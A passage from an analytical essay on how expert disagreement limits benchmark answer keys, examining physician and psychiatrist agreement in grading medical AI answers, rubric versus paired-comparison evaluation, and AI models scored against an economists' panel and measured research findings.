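
So the physicians' agreement was a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The calculation assumes that every physician passes answers at the same rate, and it ignores the few cases with three to five graders, but neither simplification is likely to change the result much. The grades cover only the 34 consensus criteria, so they don't show how well physicians would agree on the other 48,500 or so criteria.

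Disagreements between physicians also limit how often any automatic grader can agree with them. When two physicians disagree, GPT-4.1 has to disagree with one of them. Even a grader that was right every time would match individual physicians on at most about 89 percent of grades, which is the 77.5 percent of cases where they agree plus half of the rest. GPT-4.1 can therefore agree with physicians as often as another physician would, but the comparison can't show whether it recognises good answers better or worse than they do.

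### Why two physicians split

Borgohain and Mariathas found that unusually strict or lenient physicians explained little of the disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4 percent of the variance in grades, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8 percent. When they removed the grades of the seven most unusual physicians, the share of split cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

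The remaining 81.8 percent is harder to interpret. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute it to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors call noise, meaning here that particular physicians react differently to particular cases and that the same physician may judge differently on different days. But Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the answer itself, so the 81.8 percent also includes real differences in answer quality that both graders noticed. For yes-or-no grades, kappa is roughly the share of variance that two graders of the same case have in common, which is 36 percent here. The criterion can account for at most 16 points of that, so at least 20 of the 81.8 points are differences between answers on which physicians agreed. That leaves about 60 points for disagreement, which is still much more than the other parts combined.

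Borgohain and Mariathas found very little that predicts which cases clinicians will disagree on. They tested the medical specialty, the length of the answer, the wording of the criterion and numerical summaries of the whole text's meaning. None of the 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties showed a reliable difference. Their model based on features such as length and wording scored 0.58, and the summaries of meaning scored 0.485, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

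Missing information was one of the few things that made a clear difference. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share of cases on which graders split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

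Missing context or ambiguity multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. This makes sense because the graders were judging answers rather than choosing treatments. Suppose a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a child but leaves out the child's weight. One physician may accept an answer that gives doses by age, and another may insist that the AI system ask for the weight first. But when the evidence for a treatment is mixed, two physicians who would choose different treatments can still agree that a good answer should say so.

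Some of the effect may instead come from the criteria. Criteria about seeking context had the highest rate of splits of any group, at 30 percent, and they are most likely to apply to conversations where context is missing. The labels also explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, so filling in every missing weight and age would probably prevent some splits but not most of them.

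Another possible cause of disagreement is that individual physicians grade inconsistently. No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so nobody can measure this directly. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline category between harmless and cancerous, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. If much of the disagreement in HealthBench comes from this kind of inconsistency, adding graders would average it out. Adding graders would not resolve disagreement that comes from physicians holding different views about what a good answer is, but would measure it more precisely.

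### Three psychiatrists

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found much stronger signs that ratings depend on who gives them. They had four AI models each answer 90 invented messages, written as if from people with mental health problems, for a total of 360 answers. The messages covered ten dangers, such as an AI system encouraging suicidal thoughts, agreeing with a delusion or supporting continued drug use. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the rating scales and practising on other examples. Each then separately rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

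Jafari and colleagues measured reliability with a form of the intraclass correlation that also counts it as disagreement when one rater consistently scores higher than another:

| Factor | One psychiatrist's rating | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
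| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

Agreement scores below 0.40 are commonly considered poor. In the ratings for "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer explains the limits of an AI system, less than a tenth of the variation came from differences between the answers.

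Averaging helps, as the right-hand column shows. If r is the reliability of one rater, the average of k similar raters has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A builder would need about 8 psychiatrists for active listening and about 32 for boundaries to reach 0.75, which counts as excellent. The formula suggests that a larger pool would produce a stable number, although Jafari and colleagues say that larger pools cannot resolve the disagreement. Their better objection is that the number might not match any psychiatrist's judgment.

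Psychiatrist A gave the highest ratings, averaging 4.19, compared with 3.76 for B and 3.64 for C. The gap was widest on boundaries, where A averaged 3.82 and C averaged 2.13. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 on boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of reliability, was −0.203 for boundaries. Jafari and colleagues read the negative value as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. C's ratings don't fit that reading, because C gave nearly every answer the same score. Alpha can be negative just because raters use different parts of the scale. The psychiatrists had different standards, but they didn't rank the answers in opposite orders.

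The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where ratings deviated by an average of 0.60 points, followed by self-harm (0.57) and delusions (0.56). They disagreed least about answers on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), at 0.46 points. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The psychiatrists disagreed substantially on every topic, and somewhat more on those where a bad answer could be fatal.

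### Three clinical outlooks

After the ratings, Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and mostly passed answers that avoided harm even if they offered little else. B asked whether the user would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure because the user might close the chat and not try again. C stressed that the AI system has no information about a user's culture, isolation or access to care. C therefore gave high marks on boundaries only to answers that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

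These positions are reasonable, and they involve trade-offs. A blunt disclaimer might keep one user from relying too much on a chatbot but drive away another who has nobody else to talk to. B said that there is no objective test for a good response.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that C considered the answers more harmful than the others did, because C's average ratings on the two harm factors were the highest, at 4.73 and 4.78. This conclusion is doubtful because they also describe 5 as the best score on every factor. If that description is right, C thought nearly all the answers harmless and objected mainly to the lack of disclaimers. The low reliability on harm might then be partly due to the lack of harmful answers, since the intraclass correlation falls when the items vary little.

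Each outlook is represented by only one of the three raters. C may be strict because of an interest in culture, or may simply be a strict marker who explained the ratings that way when interviewers asked. Having 8,640 ratings doesn't resolve this, because they all come from the same three people. All three trained in the United States, and a different trio might have agreed far more or far less. None rated the same answer twice, so Jafari and colleagues could not measure how consistent each rater was. They accept most of these limits and call their result an existence proof. It shows that three qualified psychiatrists who have discussed a scale together can still apply it in very different ways.

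### Yes-or-no criteria and broad scales

The two studies seem to conflict. In HealthBench, the identity of the physician explained 2.4 percent of the variance, while among the psychiatrists it mattered a great deal. Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers asked. HealthBench physicians decided whether an answer met a specific criterion. The psychiatrists rated how good an answer's boundaries were from 1 to 5, and each had to decide what good boundaries are.

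If Jafari and colleagues had instead asked whether each answer states that the user is talking to an AI and not to a professional, A and C would almost certainly have agreed on nearly all 360 answers. But someone would first have had to decide whether to include that criterion and how many points to give it, and A and C would have disagreed about that. A yes-or-no rubric can thus move disagreement from grading, where researchers can measure it, to writing the rubric, where they usually don't measure it.

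HealthBench also shows signs of the psychiatrists' pattern. When Borgohain and Mariathas accounted for particular physicians being strict on particular criteria, the share of variance due to the criterion alone fell by half. Some of what had looked like differences in difficulty between criteria apparently came from individual physicians applying a criterion in their own way, as C did with boundaries. The 2.4 percent measures only differences in how strict physicians are across all criteria.

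In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians graded AI answers to clinical questions as correct or not. They agreed 84 percent of the time, with an average kappa of 0.61. When the same physicians rated how difficult the questions were, their reliability was only 0.21. They could judge correctness against medical knowledge, whereas difficulty depends on whom they imagine answering. The 0.61 and 0.21 are different statistics, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

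Agreement also depends on how much the answers differ. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) used clinicians' rubrics to rank medical notes written by AI. In the first four experiments, the typical rank correlation between two clinicians was between 0.47 and 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was between 0.38 and 0.43 in three later experiments, after the notes had improved and their scores had moved closer together. As AI answers improve, experts may agree less about which is better, even if their own judgment stays the same.

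### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to people who show signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says more than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, analysing and rating real ones, or giving general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 answers from the new model and earlier ones. They agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether an answer was desirable.

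OpenAI calls this agreement "fair", which means a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 on one common scale and 0.40 to 0.59 on the scale that Jafari and colleagues used. The percentages alone aren't enough to tell which meaning applies. Agreement of 71 to 77 percent would give a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if the reviewers had found half the answers undesirable, but 0.09 to 0.28 if they had found a fifth undesirable.

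The announcement leads with a larger figure, a 65 to 80 percent fall in undesired answers. OpenAI estimated this from real use of ChatGPT, judging answers against its own guides to good and bad behaviour, which it calls taxonomies. It also ran automatic tests based on the taxonomies. In the test on severe mental health symptoms, the share of answers that fully complied rose from 27 to 92 percent. These figures show that the model learned to follow OpenAI's guides much more closely. They are evidence of a benefit to users only to the extent that the guides are right. Outside clinicians reviewed the guides, but OpenAI's figures don't include what happened to anyone after the conversation.

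The clinicians found smaller reductions than the 65 to 80 percent that OpenAI measured. They counted 39 percent fewer undesired answers about severe symptoms, 52 percent fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42 percent fewer about emotional reliance. The figures are not directly comparable, because the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while OpenAI compared it with a version of GPT-5 from August 2025. The clinicians also judged conversations that OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty.

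The improvement could still be real despite this much disagreement. If clinicians' mistakes are unrelated to which model wrote an answer, they tend to make the two models look more alike, so the real reduction could be larger than 39 to 52 percent. A shared preference would be a greater problem. Clinicians from the same network had helped define an ideal answer, and a model trained on those ideals would naturally please reviewers who held them. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrist C might have judged the same improvements quite differently.

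### Adjudicated rubrics

One response to disagreement is to resolve it before the test begins. OpenAI did this for HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks that it released in April 2026 and built from conversations between clinicians and ChatGPT. *HealthBench Professional*, the paper that introduced the test, describes rubrics that three or more physicians wrote and revised in three phases. According to OpenMFM's 2026 review of the paper, also titled *HealthBench Professional*, one physician writes the conversation and rubric, another reviews them, and a final adjudication resolves ambiguities and confirms that the rubric is clinically accurate.

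Adjudication can catch mistakes, and a physician who explains why a dose is dangerous should change a colleague's mind. But adjudication also removes disagreement from the record. Suppose a rubric's author thinks the patient needs a scan today, the reviewer thinks a scan within a week is soon enough, and the adjudicator sides with the author. The finished rubric will require a scan today, just as it would if all three had agreed. An AI system that recommends a scan within a week will lose the same points in both cases, and anyone reading its score will assume it made a mistake.

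*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects the real outcomes of treatment, compared 1,135 rubric criteria from HealthBench Professional with published guidelines. It set aside 150 that had no medical content, such as those about formatting. Of the remaining 985, an authoritative guideline supported 881, or 89 percent, and contradicted 28. The relevant guideline did not mention the point in 67 cases, and in another 9 it stated that consensus or evidence was lacking. An AI model did most of the classifying, and the researchers allow for an error rate of up to 3 percent, or about 30 criteria, so nearly all 28 contradictions could be classification errors. The result is good evidence that the rubrics follow established medicine. But guidelines are themselves a product of expert consensus, so a rubric written from the peanut advice of 2000 would have passed the same check at the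 time.

Physicians score poorly on rubrics that other physicians have written. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, while GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0. In *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese study by Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), physicians answered 285 cases. Other physicians had written 30 yes-or-no criteria for each case, and the answers met 34 percent of them.

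The physicians may have left out things they should have included. They may also have written what they considered enough for the patient, while the rubrics listed everything an excellent answer could contain. Such a list favors AI systems that write at length, although OpenAI deducts points for very long answers. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a separate comparison in which a panel of physicians rated answers from a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, above those written by physicians on qualities such as accuracy and helpfulness. That makes it less likely that the AI systems' lead comes only from checklists, though the panel may also have preferred thorough answers.

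### Rubrics or paired comparisons

Experts can compare two answers and pick the better one instead of scoring each against a rubric. Many people find this easier, and it lets them consider qualities the rubric leaves out. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on the same legal tasks. Law is quite different from human interest, but both lack an outside check that shows which answer is best. In law, a good brief can lose a case for reasons the lawyer can't control.

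Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by creating the differences in quality themselves. For each of 30 tasks, such as drafting a memo on a merger, they told an AI model to write three documents, one at an "excellent" level, one "good" and one "intermediate". 51 lawyers either scored the three documents with a rubric or chose the better one in each pair. The better method would be the one that more often put the documents in the intended order.

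Paired comparisons seemed to work much better than rubrics. When Yang and colleagues combined the lawyers' judgments on each task, the rank correlation with the intended order averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Comparisons were also quicker, taking a median of 1.9 minutes, while rubrics took 4.7.

Individual lawyers did much worse, choosing the supposedly better document 66.9 percent of the time. The rubric scores favoured it 54.2 percent of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem mostly explains the figure of 0.908. An average of 17 lawyers judged each pair, and if 17 independent people are each right 66.9 percent of the time, their majority is right about 93 percent of the time.

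The theorem does not protect against a shared bias, and an obvious possibility here was a preference for longer documents. In 99.3 percent of the comparisons, the better document was also the longer one. Yang and colleagues therefore had the AI model write new, longer versions of the weaker documents and showed the pairs again to lawyers who had judged the originals. Across these 300 comparisons, the lawyers' preference for the better document fell from 70.3 percent to 43.7 percent once it was the shorter of the two. At that rate, a majority vote of 17 lawyers would pick it less than a third of the time.

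If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, lawyers would choose the excellent document 57 percent of the time when both were equally long. That is the midpoint of the two figures, and it is not far above the 54.2 percent for rubrics. These percentages come from different sets of judgments, and nobody tested how length affects rubric scores, so they don't prove that the methods are equally good. The preference for length wasn't necessarily a mistake, because a longer memo may cover more of what the client needs. Still, most of the apparent advantage of paired comparisons may come from detecting which document is longer.

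The rubrics failed for a different reason. When two documents of different quality were compared on a single criterion, they received the same points about three-quarters of the time. On the few documents that more than one lawyer scored, the rubric scores had a reliability of 0.44, higher than for any factor in the psychiatrists' study. Yet the scores hardly varied with the documents' intended quality.

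The intended quality levels are also questionable. When Yang and colleagues asked another AI model to choose between adjacent levels, it picked the higher one only about two-thirds of the time. Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice preferred the higher level in only 55.7 percent of paired comparisons, compared with 74.3 percent for those with four to seven years. There were only seven lawyers in the senior group, and they may have been less careful, or better at noticing that a longer and more elaborate memo was no more useful.

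Another drawback of using paired comparisons for judgments of human interest is that, like the Children and Screens vote on phones, they don't record experts' reasons. With a rubric, experts can score how well an answer forecasts pupils' well-being separately from how well it respects their wishes, so an evaluator can see which of the two an expert was rewarding.

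## Scoring AI models against a panel of economists

The Chicago panel's economists have already answered hundreds of questions on a fixed scale, so a researcher can put the same questions to an AI model and count the matches. Unlike the clinicians and lawyers, the economists don't have to read and grade each AI answer. Gürdal and Torul used this method in March 2026, in the same audit that produced the economists' confidence curve.

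The study used 885 propositions from the Kent Clark Center's American, European and finance panels, and 45,983 responses from 179 economists between November 2011 and January 2026. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek received a single prompt to act as an expert academic economist, pick one of five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", give a sentence or two of reasoning and state their confidence. The answer key for each proposition was the most common answer among the economists who responded.

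| | Same answer as the key | Within one step of the key |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 64.6% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.6% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 96.6% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 51.6% | 85.1% |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 78.0% |
| Individual economists | 52.4% | not reported |

The models chose "strongly agree" in only 0.1 percent of answers, compared with 13.1 percent for economists. When "strongly agree" was the economists' most common answer, nearly every model lost the point, even if it had answered "agree". But the models chose "agree" about 60 percent of the time, and a system that always answered "agree" would earn the point whenever that was the economists' most common answer. Gürdal and Torul don't report how such a system would score, so it is hard to say how much skill a match rate of 64.6 percent represents.

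### Models and individual economists

Thirteen of the 15 models matched the panel's most common answer more often than individual economists did. The test rewards giving the typical answer, so this doesn't make the models better economists.

This advantage can be large. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, a 2026 paper on business decisions, reports that an AI judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.715 with the average of 16 experts, while pairs of experts had an average correlation of 0.158. Much of the difference comes from averaging, which cancels individual quirks. If pairs of experts correlate at 0.158, one expert's ratings should correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. That is the fairer comparison for the AI judge's 0.715, which is still much higher.

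The economists in Gürdal and Torul's audit had an advantage of their own, because only they could abstain. They gave no opinion or abstained in 17.9 percent of cases, and their match rate covers only the questions they answered. A trade economist could skip a question about hospital mergers, while every model had to answer all 885 questions. "Uncertain" is a poor substitute for abstaining, since it can mean that the evidence is unclear, whereas an economist who abstains may not know the evidence. Its use also varied widely between models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 choosing it for about a third of the questions and Grok 4.1 for less than 1 percent.

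### Questions that split economists

The models did worse on recent questions largely because those questions are more often contested. Gürdal and Torul measured error as the average distance between the models' answers and the modal answer, in steps on the five-point scale. Once they accounted for the spread of the economists' votes and the share who were uncertain, the effect of the year shrank by 74 percent and was no longer distinguishable from zero. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of uncertain economists went with about 0.08 of a step more error.

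Gürdal and Torul take this as a sign that models depend on a clear consensus in their training data. But the answer key also becomes less reliable when economists disagree. A system that answers like a randomly chosen economist would match the modal answer 75 percent of the time if that answer had 75 percent of the votes, but only 40 percent of the time if it had 40 percent, even though the system's knowledge of economics hadn't changed.

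Economists also match one another less on contested questions. Pairs of economists gave the same answer 46.5 percent of the time on the third of questions with the least disagreement and 31.2 percent on the third with the most. For pairs of models, the rate fell from 79.6 to 61.0 percent. Gürdal and Torul don't compare the fall in the models' match rate with the fall in individual economists' match rate, which they would need to do to show that models do unusually badly on contested questions.

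Fifteen models are a poor substitute for 15 economists, because models that disagree with the panel often do so in the same direction. Across all questions, pairs of models gave the same answer 69.4 percent of the time, while a model matched the economists' most common answer only about 58 percent of the time on average.

### Health, education and welfare

The widest gap between models and economists was on health, education and welfare, the field closest to human interest. Models chose "agree" 72.4 percent of the time, compared with 40.4 percent for economists. Gürdal and Torul describe this as near-uniform agreement by models on subjects that divide economists.

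Much of the gap may come from the answer options. Across all questions, models chose "agree" 59.9 percent of the time and economists 33.3 percent, but the economists' figure leaves out those who strongly agreed and counts abstentions in the total. Including strong agreement and excluding abstentions gives 60.0 percent for models and 56.5 percent for economists. On health, education and welfare, the 32-point gap would shrink to about 7 points if economists strongly agreed and abstained at their usual rates.

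Every model also matched the panel less often, by 2.7 to 15.6 percentage points, on questions about what governments or others should do. Gürdal and Torul found these questions with a keyword search, which identified 134 of the 885 (15 percent). Sievertsen and Smith had classed 40 percent of a similar set as normative, so the keyword search probably missed many value judgments, such as statements that people would be "better off".

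### Memorised answers

The panel's votes are public, so a model's training data may include the answers it is scored against. Models can retain such material in detail. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which a model often reproduced past economic figures almost exactly, even when the researchers disguised the questions or told it to ignore later information.

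Gürdal and Torul looked for memorisation by checking whether a model's errors jumped at the date its training data ended. The test needs a long record of questions from after that cutoff, so they ran it on only two older models. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error rose by 0.213 of a step at its cutoff (p = 0.028), while Claude 3 Haiku's fell by 0.053, which is well within chance (p = 0.664). They conclude that some families of models generalise to new questions and others don't, but one model from each of two families is weak evidence for that. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that even the difference between the two models could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09).

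The overall scores are also evidence against the idea that the models simply recalled the answers. A model that had memorised the answer key and used it would match the panel on nearly every question, but no model matched even two-thirds. Models may still have absorbed the panel's general outlook, or the articles that shaped it, but economists learn from those articles too.

### Reasoning

Gürdal and Torul conclude that AI's apparent replication of expert judgment is "often an illusion" that depends on dense training data rather than genuine economic reasoning. To examine the models' reasoning, they measured how closely each model's short explanation resembled sample justifications that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written for each of the five answers. The answers inferred from these similarities matched the panel only 28.5 to 38.3 percent of the time, far less often than the models' actual votes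 did.

That could mean that the models' reasons don't support their votes, or that the measure has trouble telling a reason to agree from a reason to strongly agree. Running the economists' published comments through the same procedure would help decide, because if their comments also failed to match their votes, the measure would be at fault. Gürdal and Torul also left optional reasoning modes switched off, so they tested quick answers from every model except two DeepSeek models that reason by default. They didn't measure how much training data covered each question but inferred it from agreement among economists, which also tends to be higher when a question is easy.

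Nobody seems to have repeated the audit with newer models. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides a stronger test of whether models can do more than recall. Vivalt gave models the published plans of studies and asked them to predict results that came out after the models' training data ended. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. One of the papers that qualified for screening was about school phone bans.

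GPT-6 Astra predicted 862 results released from May 2026 onwards, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Its average squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for a forecast based on the average result of the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. GPT-5.1, an older model that Gürdal and Torul also audited, scored 0.030 on the same results. Both models therefore did better than the simple rules, and GPT-5.1 had almost certainly never seen the results.

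Vivalt can't exclude leaks, but the models still beat the averages after she removed the papers they had predicted best. The studies had detailed public plans, which may make their results easier to predict than those of most policies. She also had no human forecasts of the same results. Still, "illusion" is too strong a word for what Gürdal and Torul found. Models matched economists less often where economists disagreed, and one old model did worse on new questions, but this doesn't show that agreement on settled questions comes from recall.

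### When a system knows more than the key

An answer key from a panel becomes less useful as AI systems approach or overtake the panel's accuracy. Suppose a key for yes-or-no questions is right 90 percent of the time, and a model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's. They agree when both are right and when both are wrong:

score = key accuracy × model accuracy + (1 − key accuracy) × (1 − model accuracy)

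A model that is right 98 percent of the time scores 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 88 percent.

| System | Right answers | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|
| As accurate as the panel, with unrelated mistakes | 90% | 82% |
| More accurate than the panel, with unrelated mistakes | 98% | 88% |
| Always right | 100% | 90% |
| Copies the key | 90% | 100% |

Raising a model's accuracy from 90 to 98 percent removes four-fifths of its mistakes but adds only about 6 points to its score. A model no more accurate than the panel could gain the same 6 points by memorising 36 percent of the answer key. A system that is always right can score at most 90, so a higher score is evidence that the system shares the key's mistakes. Past a certain point, developers who train models to raise their scores are training the models to make those mistakes.

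*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) sets out a correction for imperfect human labels. With a key that is wrong 10 percent of the time in both directions, the formula is

model accuracy = (score − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1)

The correction recovers 98 percent from the unrounded score of 88.4. For the system that copies the key, it gives an impossible 112.5 percent, because that system's mistakes are related to the key's. Using the correction also requires knowing how often the key is wrong, which someone could estimate for a sample of medical facts but not for verdicts on whether a policy is in people's interest.

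A model can outperform experts even if it learned everything from them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes a simulation in which each of 100 artificial experts was right about as few as 20 percent of the facts, yet a model trained on their statements answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. The experts' wrong answers were scattered at random, so the right answer tended to appear more often than any particular wrong one. As in Condorcet's theorem, the group improves on its members only if they make different mistakes.

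If an answer key is less accurate than the models being tested, their correct answers can be marked wrong, as has happened in physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists review answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, 148 of 152 apparent errors were faults in the question, the key or the grading, and the other four were the model's mistakes. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written test, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent after the review.

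For that test and the public-source benchmarks, the physicists checked only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, so they could not find cases where it had matched an incorrect reference answer. They also removed many faulty questions, so the two scores cover different sets of questions. But they could establish the answer to a disputed problem by working through it, whereas economists who review a disputed item about welfare may only add another round of opinions.

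Some items can't be repaired because they have no stable best answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that these items can still be useful for training, where errors average out over many examples, but work poorly in a benchmark, where each label is treated as the truth. Researchers still score policy judgments against consensus. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) defines higher-quality votes as those closer to expert opinion on topics such as free trade and water fluoridation, but warns that consensus does not guarantee correctness.

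### Measured effects as the key

An AI system can score higher than the experts if the answer key comes from measurements. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) compared forecasts from four AI agents and the consensus of professional forecasters with official statistics as they came out. The professionals were nearly exact on headline inflation, and no agent improved on them. In the period just before release, every agent beat them on American jobs, producer prices and an index of service industries. If the professional forecast had been the answer key, the agents would have lost points for being more accurate.

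*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) uses an answer key of 10,490 findings that AI models extracted from 2,595 papers in leading economics and finance journals. The model being tested is given a description of a setting, such as American fast-food restaurants during a recession, and predicts whether a policy or event increased an outcome, decreased it, had no statistically significant effect or had mixed effects. Three economics professors, two of whom co-wrote the study, checked 206 of the findings and approved 83.5 percent. They rarely objected to the direction of the effects, so most of the faults were probably in other details.

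The best models predicted about 84 percent of the economics findings. But the 19 models' average accuracy was only 19 percent on findings of no significant effect, compared with 78 percent on increases and 64 percent on decreases. A school board would need to be wary of this weakness, because policies often make no detectable difference.

Models also relied too much on precedent. For 124 findings, Lee and colleagues had a comparable study from another setting with a different result. The models predicted 55.8 percent of these findings correctly without that study, but only 44.3 percent after reading its result.

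The three professors each answered ten questions per task. In the basic task they got 15 of 30 right, and the proprietary models did better on the same questions. When an earlier study suggested the wrong answer, the professors did better than the models, with 47.2 percent correct compared with 36.3. These results are too limited to rank economists against AI, because each task had only 30 answers from three people, who were often working outside their specialities. The margin of error on 15 out of 30 is about 18 percentage points either way.

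The professors' answers are a small example of how consensus can conflict with measured results. On the five basic questions that all three answered, they gave 7 correct answers out of 15 but agreed 73.3 percent of the time. If that figure is the share of pairs of answers that matched, all three must have given the same wrong answer to at least one question. An answer key based on their votes would have listed that wrong answer as correct.

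Published findings, like a panel's votes, can leak into training data, so Lee and colleagues asked the models to identify the papers behind 68 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct title, journal and at least one author for 78 percent of them, but it was no more accurate on the questions whose papers it recognised than on the rest. In a separate test on 101 findings from working papers issued after August 2025, average accuracy fell by 4.7 points for proprietary models and rose by 1.0 for open models. Memorisation may help somewhat, but it doesn't appear to explain most of the correct answers.

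### Contested findings and ideology

Much of the same team then looked for political bias. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) had four AI models judge, without seeing the results, what supporters of markets and supporters of government intervention would each expect. The two camps would expect different results for 1,056 of the 10,490 findings. The actual result matched the interventionist expectation in 507 of these cases, the pro-market expectation in 371 and neither in 178.

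Proprietary models got 60.8 percent of the contested findings right and 74.5 percent of the others. So contested questions are harder even when the answer key is a measured effect, which supports part of Gürdal and Torul's conclusion. However, much of the shortfall comes from the 178 results that neither camp would have expected. The published averages imply that the models got only about a fifth of these right.

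Of the 20 models, 17 were more accurate when the finding favoured intervention. The average gap was 10.5 percentage points, and it was still 9.5 after Lee and colleagues matched the questions for topic and difficulty. The gap was largest for healthcare (20.2 points) and for welfare and redistribution (14.7), and almost absent for trade (1.0). The three exceptions (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) were all recent models, though GPT-5.2, also recent, had a gap of 10.2 points.

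The answer key also favours intervention, in 57.7 percent of the findings that matched one of the camps. The models' predictions favoured it only slightly more often, at 59.5 percent. A system that guessed "intervention" 59.5 percent of the time, regardless of the question, would be right on 59.5 percent of the interventionist findings and 40.5 percent of the market ones, a gap of 19 points. Some of the measured bias may therefore be sensible guessing from the balance of published results. Such guessing would still mislead a health ministry considering a policy where the market view is correct.

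Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the questions economists study and the results journals accept may skew the published record. The lean also depends on which economists' answers are used as the key. In Gürdal and Torul's audit, 10 of the 15 models agreed slightly more often with economists at Chicago and the Hoover Institution, who tend to favour markets, than with those at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley.

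### Effects and welfare

A published estimate can settle whether a policy changed a particular outcome, for particular people, over a particular period. Reducing the estimate to a direction loses much of that information. EconCausal's rules would label Allcott and colleagues' estimate of how phone bans affect test scores "no effect" and Burland and colleagues' "increase", even though the two estimates are nearly equal. A study may also find "no significant effect" because it was too small to detect one, and a positive average can hide losses to some people.

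The direction of an effect also doesn't show whether it is good or how much it matters compared with other effects. Researchers add those judgments when they combine results. To chart her results, Vivalt had to decide which direction of each outcome counted as good. When she ranked effects to see which ones a policymaker might select, she gave equal value to a one-standard-deviation improvement in any outcome. On that ranking, a large enough rise in the chance that a shop visitor buys something, which was one of the outcomes she asked about, would come ahead of a smaller improvement in health.

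## Value judgments inside expert answers

Vivalt's equal weighting of outcomes is a value judgment that a reader can see and change. Many expert answers contain value judgments that neither the experts nor their readers notice. Value smuggling is presenting a contestable value judgment as an expert finding of fact, and people can do it without meaning to.

### Mixed claims

Psychologists have reported that people with long commutes tend to have lower well-being. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova uses this as an example of a mixed claim, which she defines as an empirical claim about a cause or a statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment. A prudential judgment is about what is good for the person in question.

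To measure well-being, researchers have to decide what it is. Psychologists mostly choose between a favourable balance of feelings, satisfaction with life, and flourishing, which covers things like competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. Their choice limits what they can find. Alexandrova points out that researchers who use a life satisfaction questionnaire can't discover a constant complainer whose life is going well. She thinks researchers rely on a value judgment whether they choose a measure deliberately or just use the standard one in their field.

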